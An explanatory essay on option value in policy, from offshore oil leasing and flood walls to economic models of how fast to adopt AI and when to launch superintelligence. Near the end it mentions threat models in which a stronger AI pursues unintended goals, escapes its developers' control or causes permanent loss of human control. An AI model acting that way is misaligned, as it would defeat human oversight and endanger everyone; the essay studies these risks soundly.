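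The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires a federal agency to publish a detailed statement before it takes a major action that will significantly affect the environment. Among other things, the statement must list any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources. In 2023, Congress limited this requirement to federal resources. The agency doesn't have to put a value on the options these commitments close off, and it may go ahead once it has disclosed them.

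Courts also consider whether the government has made an irreversible commitment when deciding if someone can sue yet. The Interior Department oversees offshore oil development in four stages. It sets a five-year schedule of lease sales, sells the leases, reviews companies' exploration plans and then reviews their development plans. Courts have ruled that a challenge to the schedule under the National Environmental Policy Act is too early until the government issues leases, because only then has it made an irreversible commitment. The judges reasoned that opponents lose little by waiting, since nobody will have drilled in the meantime.

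### The offshore-drilling case

The fullest judicial treatment of option value is *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), a dispute over one of these schedules. For 2012 to 2017 the department planned up to 15 lease sales, twelve in the Gulf of Mexico and three off Alaska. The Center for Sustainable Economy, an Oregon non-profit, asked a federal appeals court to strike the plan down. Michael Livermore, who argued the case for the centre, had already set out the economic argument in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue* (2013). He wrote that officials often treat offshore drilling as a now-or-never choice and so mishandle the option to wait.

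Suppose that leasing an area brings 5 in oil profits and causes environmental damage of either 0 or 6, with equal probability. Leasing now is worth 5 − 3 = 2, which is more than the 0 from never leasing. If the department waits five years and learns which damage figure is right, it will lease only if the damage is 0. That plan is worth 2.5 in five years' time. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the lower of the two rates in the 2003 circular, this is 2.16 today, so waiting is slightly better. At the circular's other rate, 7 per cent, it is only 1.78, so the department should lease now.

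The centre argued that the department had acted irrationally by leaving out the value of waiting for information. The law on offshore leasing requires the department to time sales so that they balance the chance of finding oil against the risk of damage, which the centre took to include weighing the advantages of delay. An earlier ruling required the department to quantify costs where it can, and the centre said economists know how to quantify the value of waiting.

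Judge Nina Pillard, writing for herself and Chief Judge Merrick Garland, accepted much of the economics. The department could lease this year, next year or in fifty years. Each day of delay has a cost, because usable fuel stays in the ground. But in the meantime scientists learn more about the damage from fossil fuels, drilling may become cheaper and safer, and other energy sources may reduce the need for oil. She concluded that there is "a tangible present economic benefit to delaying the decision to drill". In a footnote she explained that any decision that can be put off behaves like an option.

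The centre still lost, because the judges found that it was not irrational for the department to consider the value of delay without putting a dollar figure on it. The department had looked at postponing sales until it knew more about oil-spill response and drilling safety, and it had scheduled the sales in the Chukchi and Beaufort Seas, off northern Alaska, late in the programme to allow time for more research.

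Their main reason was that nobody had an established method for this kind of problem. The centre had not proposed one and conceded that the oil industry had no settled practice of valuing information about environmental effects. To produce a figure, the department would have had to forecast progress in drilling, shipping, oceanography and alternative energy, and put values on benefits and harms nobody had yet identified. In support, Pillard quoted Livermore, who had written in his own article that such an analysis would need a "substantial amount of data".

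She called the holding narrow. She wrote that the department may not replace well-established calculations with words whenever convenient, and that if the method had been in common use, it might have been irrational not to follow it. The third judge, David Sentelle, would have dismissed the case because he doubted that the centre had a right to sue. He expressed no disagreement with the reasoning on option value.

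The centre also challenged how the department had calculated the cost of not leasing. Officials had assumed that Americans would replace most of the missing oil and gas with onshore production and imports, which would pollute the air near cities and cause more tanker spills near the coast. They totalled these costs nationally and assigned each area a share in proportion to its expected output. The centre wanted them to count only the damage that would occur in each area, which would have favoured not leasing in Alaska. The judges upheld the department's method as reasonable, though debatable. Under that method, delay can also harm the environment, and a full calculation of option value would have to include this harm.

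Livermore later wrote in The Conversation's *Offshore drilling* that the court had rejected the now-or-never fallacy even though it let the plan stand. That is a fair reading of the opinion, but the ruling gave the department little reason to produce a figure. Under the ruling, an agency has to use a method only after others have made it routine, so nobody is required to use it first.

### What the Interior Department did next

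The department's next plan, the *2017–2022 Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Leasing Proposed Final Program* (2016) from its Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), has a ten-page section on information and uncertainty, followed by an analysis of *hurdle prices*. A hurdle price is a trigger value for the price of oil and gas. If the department expects a higher price at the start of the programme, leasing promptly is worth more than waiting. BOEM found no reason to exclude any area on price alone, but noted that the department might remove areas for other reasons, such as the environment. The final schedule had ten sales in the Gulf, one in Cook Inlet, near Anchorage, and none in the Chukchi or Beaufort Seas.

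BOEM's records also show that when the government rejected bids as too low and offered the same blocks again, it received $1.8 billion for them, a gain of $1.2 billion. Some of that gain may reflect higher oil prices, and the money came later. Companies sometimes made large discoveries on blocks that officials had expected to be worth less than nothing. In those cases, the company had often obtained new seismic data after winning the lease, or someone had drilled a well nearby. Waiting would not have produced all of this information, because companies pay for surveys and wells once they have a lease.

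Under President Biden, the offshore oil and gas leasing plan for 2024 to 2029 had only three sales, all in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Interior Department proposed replacing it with BOEM's *11th National Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Leasing Draft Proposed Program* (2025), which lists 34 sales, including 21 off Alaska and six off California. The proposal presents option value as an argument for leasing. Expected prices exceeded the hurdle price in every proposed area with potential for development, so BOEM concluded that holding the sales would be worth more than not holding them.

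Option theory allows that conclusion, since a high enough price makes it right to stop waiting. A long list also makes some sense at this stage. The document is the first of three proposals, and officials can still remove areas as they learn more, so including an area keeps a choice open. But BOEM adds that the department may include areas even where the hurdle price counts against them, so the hurdle price informs the decision but does not bind it.

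Congress has removed the choice for some sales. A law of July 2025 requires the department to hold at least 30 sales in the Gulf by 2040 and six in Cook Inlet by 2032, even if it calculates that one of these areas would be worth more in ten years.

### Flood walls and wetlands

The Green Book is the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending. Its 2009 supplementary guidance on adapting to climate change recommends real options analysis when the future is uncertain, people will learn more about it, and a project can be built with some flexibility. A standard example is a town paying extra for a sea wall that it can raise later.

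Suppose a town needs at least a low wall today. In thirty years it will know whether the sea has risen enough to require a high one, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it will have. A high wall costs 100 and a low wall 60. For 65, the town can build a low wall on wider foundations, which it can raise later for 40. At the Green Book's usual discount rate of 3.5 per cent, the present value of a cost in thirty years is about 36 per cent of the full amount.

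| Plan | Expected cost today |
|---|---|
| High wall now | 100 |
| Low wall now, new high wall later if needed | 78 |
| Low wall on wide foundations, raised later if needed | 72 |

The wide foundations cost 5 more than ordinary ones and save 60 in thirty years if the sea rises, a saving with an expected value today of about 11. They are worth buying as long as the town puts the chance of a high sea above 23 per cent, so it doesn't need a precise forecast. They are an example of the kind of option Sunstein has in mind, since the town pays a little now to be able to prevent a harm later. The Environment Agency follows similar reasoning for London in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan. It keeps the present Thames Barrier in use, monitors the sea level and will decide later what should follow the barrier.

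The OECD's guidance on environmental cost-benefit analysis tells analysts not to add quasi-option value to the other values of a forest or a reef. The OECD also found that estimates of quasi-option value were still rare. In a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, Erwin Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to count benefits to people in other countries and how fast forests will gain value as they become scarcer. An earlier study by other economists had a similar result, but two studies can't establish a general rule.

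Surveys suggest that ordinary people value the chance to learn before committing to a project. In 2008 Jay Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. They estimated that people would need compensation worth over 75 per cent of their average willingness to pay for the improvement to commit to it now instead of waiting a year to learn more. On the Italian island of Sardinia, people offered more for coastal wetland restoration plans that avoided irreversible steps until researchers knew more about the wetland. The wish to learn counted against an environmental project in Iowa but favoured the more cautious version of one in Sardinia. If a survey asks only what people would pay for a project today, their answers may already reflect this effect, so an analyst who then subtracts an option value could count it twice.

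### Why agencies seldom put a number on it

Option value is hard to estimate in practice because, as the judges described, analysts can't use market prices to predict what scientists will discover about an Arctic sea, or when. The Costa Rican result is a further reason to focus on the ordinary costs and benefits instead, since better estimates of those may change the answer more.

Institutions add to the difficulty. Officials usually compare a proposal with doing nothing, and consider deciding in five years only if someone lists it as an option. A minister who waits also has to deal with the problems delay causes, while a successor may get the credit for the better decision.

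Describing the value of delay in words can be enough when it leads to a different decision, as when the Interior Department moved the Arctic sales to the end of its schedule. But outsiders can't check such a description. An official can write that delay has informational value and then either lease at once or postpone for a decade, and nobody can tell from that statement whether the decision was right.

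A break-even calculation would avoid most of the forecasting. In the leasing example, the department can work out what delay costs without predicting any discovery. It can then calculate how likely it must be to learn the true damage within five years for waiting to pay. That probability is 64 per cent at a discount rate of 3 per cent, and 42 per cent at 2 per cent. At 7 per cent, waiting doesn't pay even if the department is certain to learn the damage by then. Critics could then argue about how likely researchers are to settle the matter in five years, which experts on oil spills can assess.

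This still requires a figure for the damage, which is hardest to supply when money can't make up for the loss. The department can instead report how large the damage would have to be to justify waiting. If it is sure to learn the truth in five years, waiting is better once the damage in the bad case exceeds 5.7 at a discount rate of 3 per cent, or 6.4 at 7 per cent. Officials would still have to judge whether a ruined coastline is worse than that, but they would have to make that judgment publicly.

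## Adopting a dangerous technology while learning about its harms

Leasing an oil field is a single decision that a government can postpone. But a technology such as AI spreads through an economy gradually, so a government that fears unknown harms has to decide how fast it should spread. Economists have built several models of this choice since 2023 and reached conflicting conclusions about whether the prospect of learning about the harms calls for slower or faster adoption. Most of these models address how to use a technology that already exists, not how long to delay developing it.

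### A disaster that may never come

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous, and only then can a disaster occur. The disaster arrives at a constant hazard rate λ, and from then on every sector that uses the technology suffers damage each year. Sectors then go back to the old technology if they can, but each has a probability η of being unable to. Secondary schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

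Let μ be the probability that the technology is dangerous, in the eyes of a planner who acts for society. Time without a disaster lowers it:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

This equation has the same form as the one for the gambler at the slot machine, except that a quiet year is now good news rather than bad. Suppose the planner starts out believing there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 0.3 a year. A dangerous technology then has a 22 per cent chance of getting through five years without a disaster. Out of 100 possible worlds, the technology is dangerous in 20, and about 4.5 of those have no disaster in the first five years. Neither do the 80 safe worlds. After five quiet years, the planner should therefore put the chance that the technology is dangerous at 4.5 out of 84.5, or about 5 per cent.

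If the two technologies suit a sector equally well, it should use the new one when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are what the sector produces in a year with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, ρ is the discount rate, and δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of Q_N. The left side is this year's extra output. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster happens and the sector can't switch back. The bracket is what the sector would then lose, which is the old output it could have returned to plus the excess of the damage over the new output.

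Until a disaster strikes, sectors can change technology freely, so the planner can decide each year based only on how high the risk seems that year. Building in the valley, by contrast, removed the choice immediately. Acemoglu and Lensman describe gradual adoption as a way to allow more learning, but in their model the planner learns equally fast whatever she does. Gradual adoption helps because it limits how many sectors a disaster could leave stuck with the technology while the risk still seems high.

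The table applies their formula to their own illustrative figures. The initial probability that the technology is dangerous is 20 per cent, the disaster rate is 0.05 a year, half of the sectors cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should use it if it grows 2.6% a year | If it grows 3.8% a year |
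|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Adoption speeds up even though μ, the perceived probability of harm, falls by fewer percentage points each decade. The expected loss is proportional to μ, so each time μ halves, the planner can accept roughly twice as much damage, and many more sectors can adopt the technology. Adoption also speeds up because the new technology's lead in output keeps growing. This acceleration depends partly on sectors differing in how much damage they would do. If they differ instead in how much they gain, learning tends to slow adoption over time.

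The last column shows the model's most surprising result, that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after the early years. This is because a better technology does more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay loses little of the benefits' value when they grow almost as fast as people discount them. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

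The adoption times in the table depend on guesses, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. If the disaster rate were 0.3 a year instead of 0.05, every sector should be using the slower-growing technology after about 16 years instead of 43, because any danger would become apparent sooner.

### Why firms adopt too early

Firms follow the same rule but count only the damage that falls on them. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a firm counts the square root of its sector's damage, so it treats a loss to society of four times its output as a loss of twice its output. With growth of 2.6 per cent, 92 per cent of sectors would be using the technology after thirty years without a disaster, compared with the 29 per cent that is best for society. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms,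 so they would be among the first to adopt.

A tax on use can correct this if the government sets each sector's tax equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. In the thirtieth year, a sector whose firms take into account only half of a damage of four would pay about 19 per cent of its output. The tax eventually falls to zero if the disaster rate exceeds the technology's growth rate, because the perceived chance of disaster then falls faster than the possible damage grows.

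Such a tax requires detailed knowledge of every sector. A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, so it works fully only if the technology does the most damage to firms in the same sectors where it does the most damage to society. The alternative is a *regulatory sandbox*, in which low-damage sectors choose freely when to adopt and the others must wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone, and that combining it with a tax is better still. The government must still know which sectors are dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable, since the European Union's AI Act already sorts uses by risk.

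### If people discover harm only through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different conclusion by assuming instead that people learn about AI's harms only through its use. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful and a share x of the economy uses it in the first period, people discover the harm before the second period with probability x.

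Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period, that a harmful AI also does damage of 4 per period, and that next period's results count nine-tenths as much as today's. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 27 per cent expects 1 − 0.27 × 4 = −0.08 from each period of use. If she can't learn anything, she should never adopt. But if use reveals whether the AI is harmful and she can then stop, she loses an expected 0.08 now from full adoption and has a 73 per cent chance of gaining 1 next period, so adoption is worth −0.08 + 0.9 × 0.73 ≈ 0.58.

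The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period. In the laboratory cases, researchers have a 50% chance of finding the harm before the second period, whether or not anyone uses AI.

| How people discover the harm | Can they undo adoption? | Chance of harm 20% | Chance of harm 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 100% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
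| Through use | No | 69% | 45% |
| In a laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In a laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is permanent and only use reveals the harm, a planner who would otherwise have adopted the technology everywhere holds back in case the harm proves serious, while one who would otherwise have stayed out adopts it in part of the economy to learn how harmful it is. If a laboratory can reveal the harm instead, a planner facing permanent adoption waits for the results, as in the valley example.

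Acemoglu and Lensman assume the laboratory case, so in their model fear of the technology fades at the same rate however many sectors use it. Gans attributes the disagreement to this assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They add that early adoption might instead speed up learning or increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to later work.

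The better assumption depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in use as under test, but doubts that they work where AI changes how people behave. A test might show that students lose motivation when AI makes their assignments easy, but miss the gains from personal tutoring that come later. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and the replacement of workers as other harms that are hard to judge without real deployment.

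In this model, people can undo adoption by no longer using AI, but they still suffer the first period's damage. With a 27 per cent chance of harm, a planner should not adopt AI to learn about its harms if one period of damage would exceed about 6.1 times the benefit, even if she could stop immediately afterwards. The case for faster adoption therefore applies to harms that are moderate while people are learning about them, such as disruption in schools, but not to a disaster that is itself permanent.

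Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, proposes small experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. Such experiments have no special role in his model, because using AI in a tenth of the economy has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the harm. They are most useful when a small trial is more likely to reveal harm than its size would suggest, as the trial in the valley was. In the longer paper he also recommends developing several kinds of AI, so that people can switch if the leading kind proves harmful.

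### A speed limit for a regulator who knows less than the firm

Regulators may not know which kind of learning to expect. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. Some side effects may appear only after the technology has been in wide use for some time. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing than society to take the risk because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain. Neither the firm nor the regulator can reverse an increase in scale.

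The regulator works out how fast she would expand the technology if she controlled it herself and knew only what she knows now. She makes that path the upper limit and adjusts it as she learns. Below the limit, the firm pays no tax and may expand as slowly as it likes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences of this kind it might have.

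An example with a single step shows why. Suppose society gains 4 from the step if the technology is safe and loses 6 if it is not, and the regulator puts the chance of harm at 30 per cent. The step is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, so she allows it. The firm gets the full gain but bears only half of any loss, so it will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of harm is above 57 per cent. If the firm knows no more than she does, it takes the step, and society can expect 1. If it has learned enough to hold back, society would also want it to, because society has more to lose. So when the regulator allows the step, society's expected gain is at least 1, however much the firm may learn before acting.

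A tax can do worse if the regulator misjudges how much of the loss the firm bears. By charging 1.2 for the step, she could make this firm stop at a 40 per cent chance of harm, where society would stop. But if she is wrong and the firm bears the whole loss, the tax leaves it with an expected payoff of −0.2, and it gives up a step that society wants.

They also prove that, if the technology can be adopted at only a finite number of scales, the adaptive limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. This matters because a firm that expected her to abandon the policy might change its plans to influence her.

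The guarantee protects the regulator against surprises about the firm, but not against her own misjudgment of the danger. If she initially put the chance of harm at 30 per cent when she should have put it at 60, the step she allowed was worth −2. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### Releases that a company can and cannot take back

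The speed limit treats every increase in scale as permanent, but AI companies can easily reverse some of their changes. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models a company with two options. A *patch* is cheap and easy to reverse, while a *pivot*, such as a new base model, costs more and is harder to reverse. The company privately observes the fluctuating state of its technology and reputation. It patches when that state falls to a lower trigger and pivots when it rises to an upper one, so long quiet periods alternate with sudden releases.

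The company also chooses how often to publish results on performance and safety. In the model, its best policy is to stop publishing for a short time just before a major release. It announces these pauses, so customers don't treat the silence as a bad sign. But anyone who relies on its reports would then receive no new evidence just before a step that is hard to reverse. Buhai suggests using release notes and published evaluations to test whether companies pause in this way. The model covers what is best for the company and its investors, and doesn't include harm to anyone else.

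### How much a quiet record proves

Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans all let the planner's fear fall when nothing bad has happened. How far it should fall depends on how likely a dangerous technology was to cause a disaster by now. Let H be the sum of the yearly hazard rates that a dangerous technology would have had over the quiet period. Then

odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × e^(−H).

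In the five-year example, H is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, which cuts the odds by more than three-quarters. The table compares this with two other patterns, again starting from a fear of 20 per cent.

| Yearly disaster rate if the technology is dangerous | Fear after five quiet years | Chance of disaster in year one | Chance of disaster in year six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 5% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.01 at first, doubling every year | 15% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
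| Zero for five years, then 0.3 | 20% | 0% | 5.2% |

In the middle row, the planner is right to think it slightly less likely that the technology is dangerous. But the chance of a disaster in the coming year is more than twenty times what it was at the start, so a planner who expanded the technology's use because no disaster had happened yet would be expanding it as the risk rose.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model rules this pattern out, because greater capability makes a disaster more damaging but no more likely. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), the danger rises with capability, because a stronger AI model is more likely to pursue goals its developers didn't intend and better able to escape their control. The paper separates the hazard of operating a model of a given strength, which adds up month by month, from the hazard of moving to a stronger one. Years without trouble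 at one level are evidence about operating models of that strength, but much weaker evidence about the next step up. Similarly, the town couldn't tell from clear water in the lake what the next unit of pollution would do.

The last row describes early versions that differ in kind from later ones. A system that only answers questions, for instance, may reveal little about one that acts on its own. Learning by use then loses most of its value. Suppose that in Gans's model even full use of an early version would expose the harm only one time in ten. The planner who sees a 27 per cent chance of harm, and who should otherwise adopt everywhere, should now stay out.

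A record without disasters is also weaker evidence of safety because nobody knows the disaster rate in advance. If a dangerous technology is equally likely to have a rate of 0.3 or 0.01 a year, five years without a disaster lower the probability that the technology is dangerous from 20 to 13 per cent. If the rate were known to be 0.3, the probability would fall to 5 per cent. Most of the remaining 13 per cent comes from the possibility that the technology is dangerous at the lower rate, which another five years without a disaster would hardly reduce.

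A record without bad news can lead a firm to continue for too long. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the learning process that would harm society most under a policy without a hard limit, such as a tax proportional to the amount of research. In this process, the firm learns nothing at first, and then each stage without bad news makes it just optimistic enough to continue, even though stopping would be better for society given the same belief. They consider this pattern natural when harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic. A hard limit guards against this by stopping the firm however optimistic it has become.

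In their June 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo are more relaxed about AI's own record. They judge the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful systems premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. Even if they are right about those three years, the record is evidence only about the systems people had built by then. To justify lowering the estimated probability that a technology is dangerous from 20 per cent to 1 per cent because it has not yet caused a disaster, an official would have to show that a dangerous technology would have had about a 96 per cent chance of causing one already.

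## How long to delay advanced AI: what the timing models say

In the adoption models, the technology already exists. Other models are about when to launch an AI system that nobody has built yet. The system could kill everyone, but it could also remove many of the dangers people already face. In most of these models, the launch is a single irreversible step that safety research makes less risky over time.

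### The simplest rule

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits the simplest timing rule to a 2021 model by Binder. Waiting makes the launch safer, but something else may go wrong in the meantime. Let m be the background hazard rate and p(t) the chance that a launch at time t ends in catastrophe. The chance of surviving the wait and then launching safely is

e^(−mt) × [1 − p(t)].

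The planner should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing faster, in proportional terms, than the background hazard:

−p′(t)/[1 − p(t)] > m.

Suppose the launch risk is 20 per cent today and falls at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year, so p(t) = 0.2e^(−0.2t). The chance of a safe launch is 80 per cent today and rising by 4 percentage points a year, a proportional gain of 5 per cent. If the background hazard is one person's 2.5 per cent yearly chance of death, she should wait about three years, until the proportional gain falls to 2.5 per cent. If the background hazard is a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of human extinction from other causes, the best delay is about eighteen years.

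| Delay | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today lives to see a safe launch | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 2.9 years | 11% | 83% | 89% |
| 18.5 years | 0.5% | 63% | 98% |

The safety research is the same in both cases. The long delay is best for humanity, but it lowers the individual's chance of survival by 20 percentage points compared with the short delay, because she may die of something else before the launch. So two people who agree about every risk can disagree by fifteen years about when to launch if one considers humanity's survival and the other considers the individual's.

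### Counting the years of people alive today

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, counts only people who already exist and measures outcomes in years of life. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. If a launch of superintelligence goes well, he expects it to cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, launching at once is better than never launching when

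(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

Bostrom titles his table of these figures "Acceptable AI-risk", but in reply to readers he said it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The calculation shows only that launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk below that level, and it leaves out the option of launching later.

The break-even risk also depends heavily on how many years a successful launch would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. Discounting future years also lowers the break-even risk. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years count as about 33 and the 40 expected without a launch count as about 18, so the break-even risk falls to 44 per cent.

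To find the best date, Bostrom lets safety research remove a fixed share of the remaining launch risk each year. Without discounting, the best delay is

t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the launch risk today, r is the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. With m₁ set to zero, this is Binder's rule for one person. The table applies the formula to Bostrom's death rates.

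| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Best delay in years if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 31.4 |
| 10% | 19% | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes only 1 per cent of it each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by half a percentage point, while about 2.5 per cent of people die. If research removes 90 per cent of the risk each year, nearly all of it is gone within two years. The best delay is longest at intermediate rates, where progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes years to accumulate.

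A government could misread a short delay, which can mean either that researchers have made the system safe or that they are making so little progress that people gain by launching despite the risk. In the top row, people should launch at any risk below 69 per cent.

Discounting usually lengthens the delay. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent lengthens the delay from 0.7 to 2.6 years. Bostrom finds that the effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better than life today, because impatient people then lose more by waiting. Risk aversion about length of life also lengthens the delay, but only somewhat at the levels he takes from health economics.

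The best date also differs from person to person. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, someone who expects to live ten more years should want a launch after about four months, while someone who expects to live sixty more should want to wait nearly thirteen years. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay.

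### A pause just before the launch

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research progresses at a constant rate. He divides the wait into the years before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects a burst of safety progress once AGI exists, because researchers will no longer be limited to weaker systems and can study it directly and use its abilities in their work. He expects progress to slow later as they run out of easier problems.

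For example, suppose the risk is 20 per cent when the system is ready. Research reduces it at a rate of 70 per cent a year for four months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and at 5 per cent after that. According to the formula, people should wait until the risk falls to 2 per cent at the first rate or 8 per cent at the second, but at the third they should launch at any risk below 32 per cent. The risk is 13 per cent after four months and 10 per cent after sixteen. They should therefore launch after sixteen months, because research then becomes too slow to justify waiting longer.

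In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. Sometimes it is also best to reach AGI sooner, so that the productive stage of safety research starts earlier. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on a burst of safety progress during that stage, which is an assumption about research on systems nobody has yet built.

The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during it. Bostrom thinks systems close to AGI could provoke a war or make new weapons easier to produce, which would favour a shorter pause. Better medicine would favour a longer one. If death rates were certain to fall by 90 per cent five years from now, people who waited fifty years would face about the same risk of death as they now face in ten.

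### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Häggström's first objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the other perspective for later work. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if policymakers may act on it.

Even modest concern for later generations lengthens the delay considerably. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and progress reduces it by 10 per cent a year, the table gives a delay of 9.4 years, by which time the risk would be 19 per cent. People willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for a safer launch could wait 19.6 years, by which time it would be 6 per cent.

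Häggström's second objection is that most people care about more than their own well-being. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, but argues that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents would wait for the sake of their grandchildren and the young would hurry for the sake of their parents. That argument covers only people who are alive now. Many of them also want humanity to continue after their death, so ignoring that wish misrepresents the interests of the people Bostrom counts.

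Third, Häggström argues that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A calculation of average life expectancy can't settle this objection, because the result would be the same whether or not people had agreed to the risk.

Other readers pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity would pass the test if the survivors lived for 1,400 years, since 4 per cent of 1,400 is 56, which is more than 40. An average over the population can be the same whether everyone shares a risk or a plan sacrifices most people for the rest. Some readers also noted that death is the worst outcome in the model, although a powerful AI, or the people controlling it, could do worse things to people than kill them.

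In defending the paper, Bostrom writes that it works out one part of a larger moral view and doesn't by itself support any particular policy. On that reading, his main result is that people who consider only their own years of life may rationally accept risks that would be reckless for humanity.

### How much extra wealth is worth

The value of a successful launch also depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones's 2024 paper "The A.I. Dilemma" has a planner choose how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best duration depends strongly on that rate of decline.

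In a simplified example, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year. The planner can stop using it at any time and keep the consumption reached by then. She wants to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the well-being of survivors, with extinction counted as zero. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's.

| Well-being | Value today | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
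|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln c | 6 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 7 − 1/c | 6 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

The value of life today is the same on both curves, and so is the value of a small increase in consumption. The curves differ only in how fast the value of extra consumption declines as consumption rises. On the second curve, well-being can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven.

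Jones also found that the planner tolerates much more risk if AI reduces ordinary mortality. In the example, a launch that doubled everyone's remaining years would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent on either curve, even if consumption didn't rise. Extra years don't lose their value as people get richer, which is why the high figures in Bostrom's paper come from longer lives rather than economic growth.

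### Danger from having a model and from building a stronger one

In Bostrom's basic models, a finished system does no harm until people launch it. Gan drops this assumption. An AI company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, and its hazard rate is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

F measures the capability of the company's best model. The two terms in brackets are the dangers mentioned earlier, the *state hazard* of operating a model that strong and the *step hazard* of moving to a stronger one. The step hazard depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Gan takes the distinction between state and step hazards from a 2014 book by Bostrom. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase in S of about 0.69 halves both hazards.

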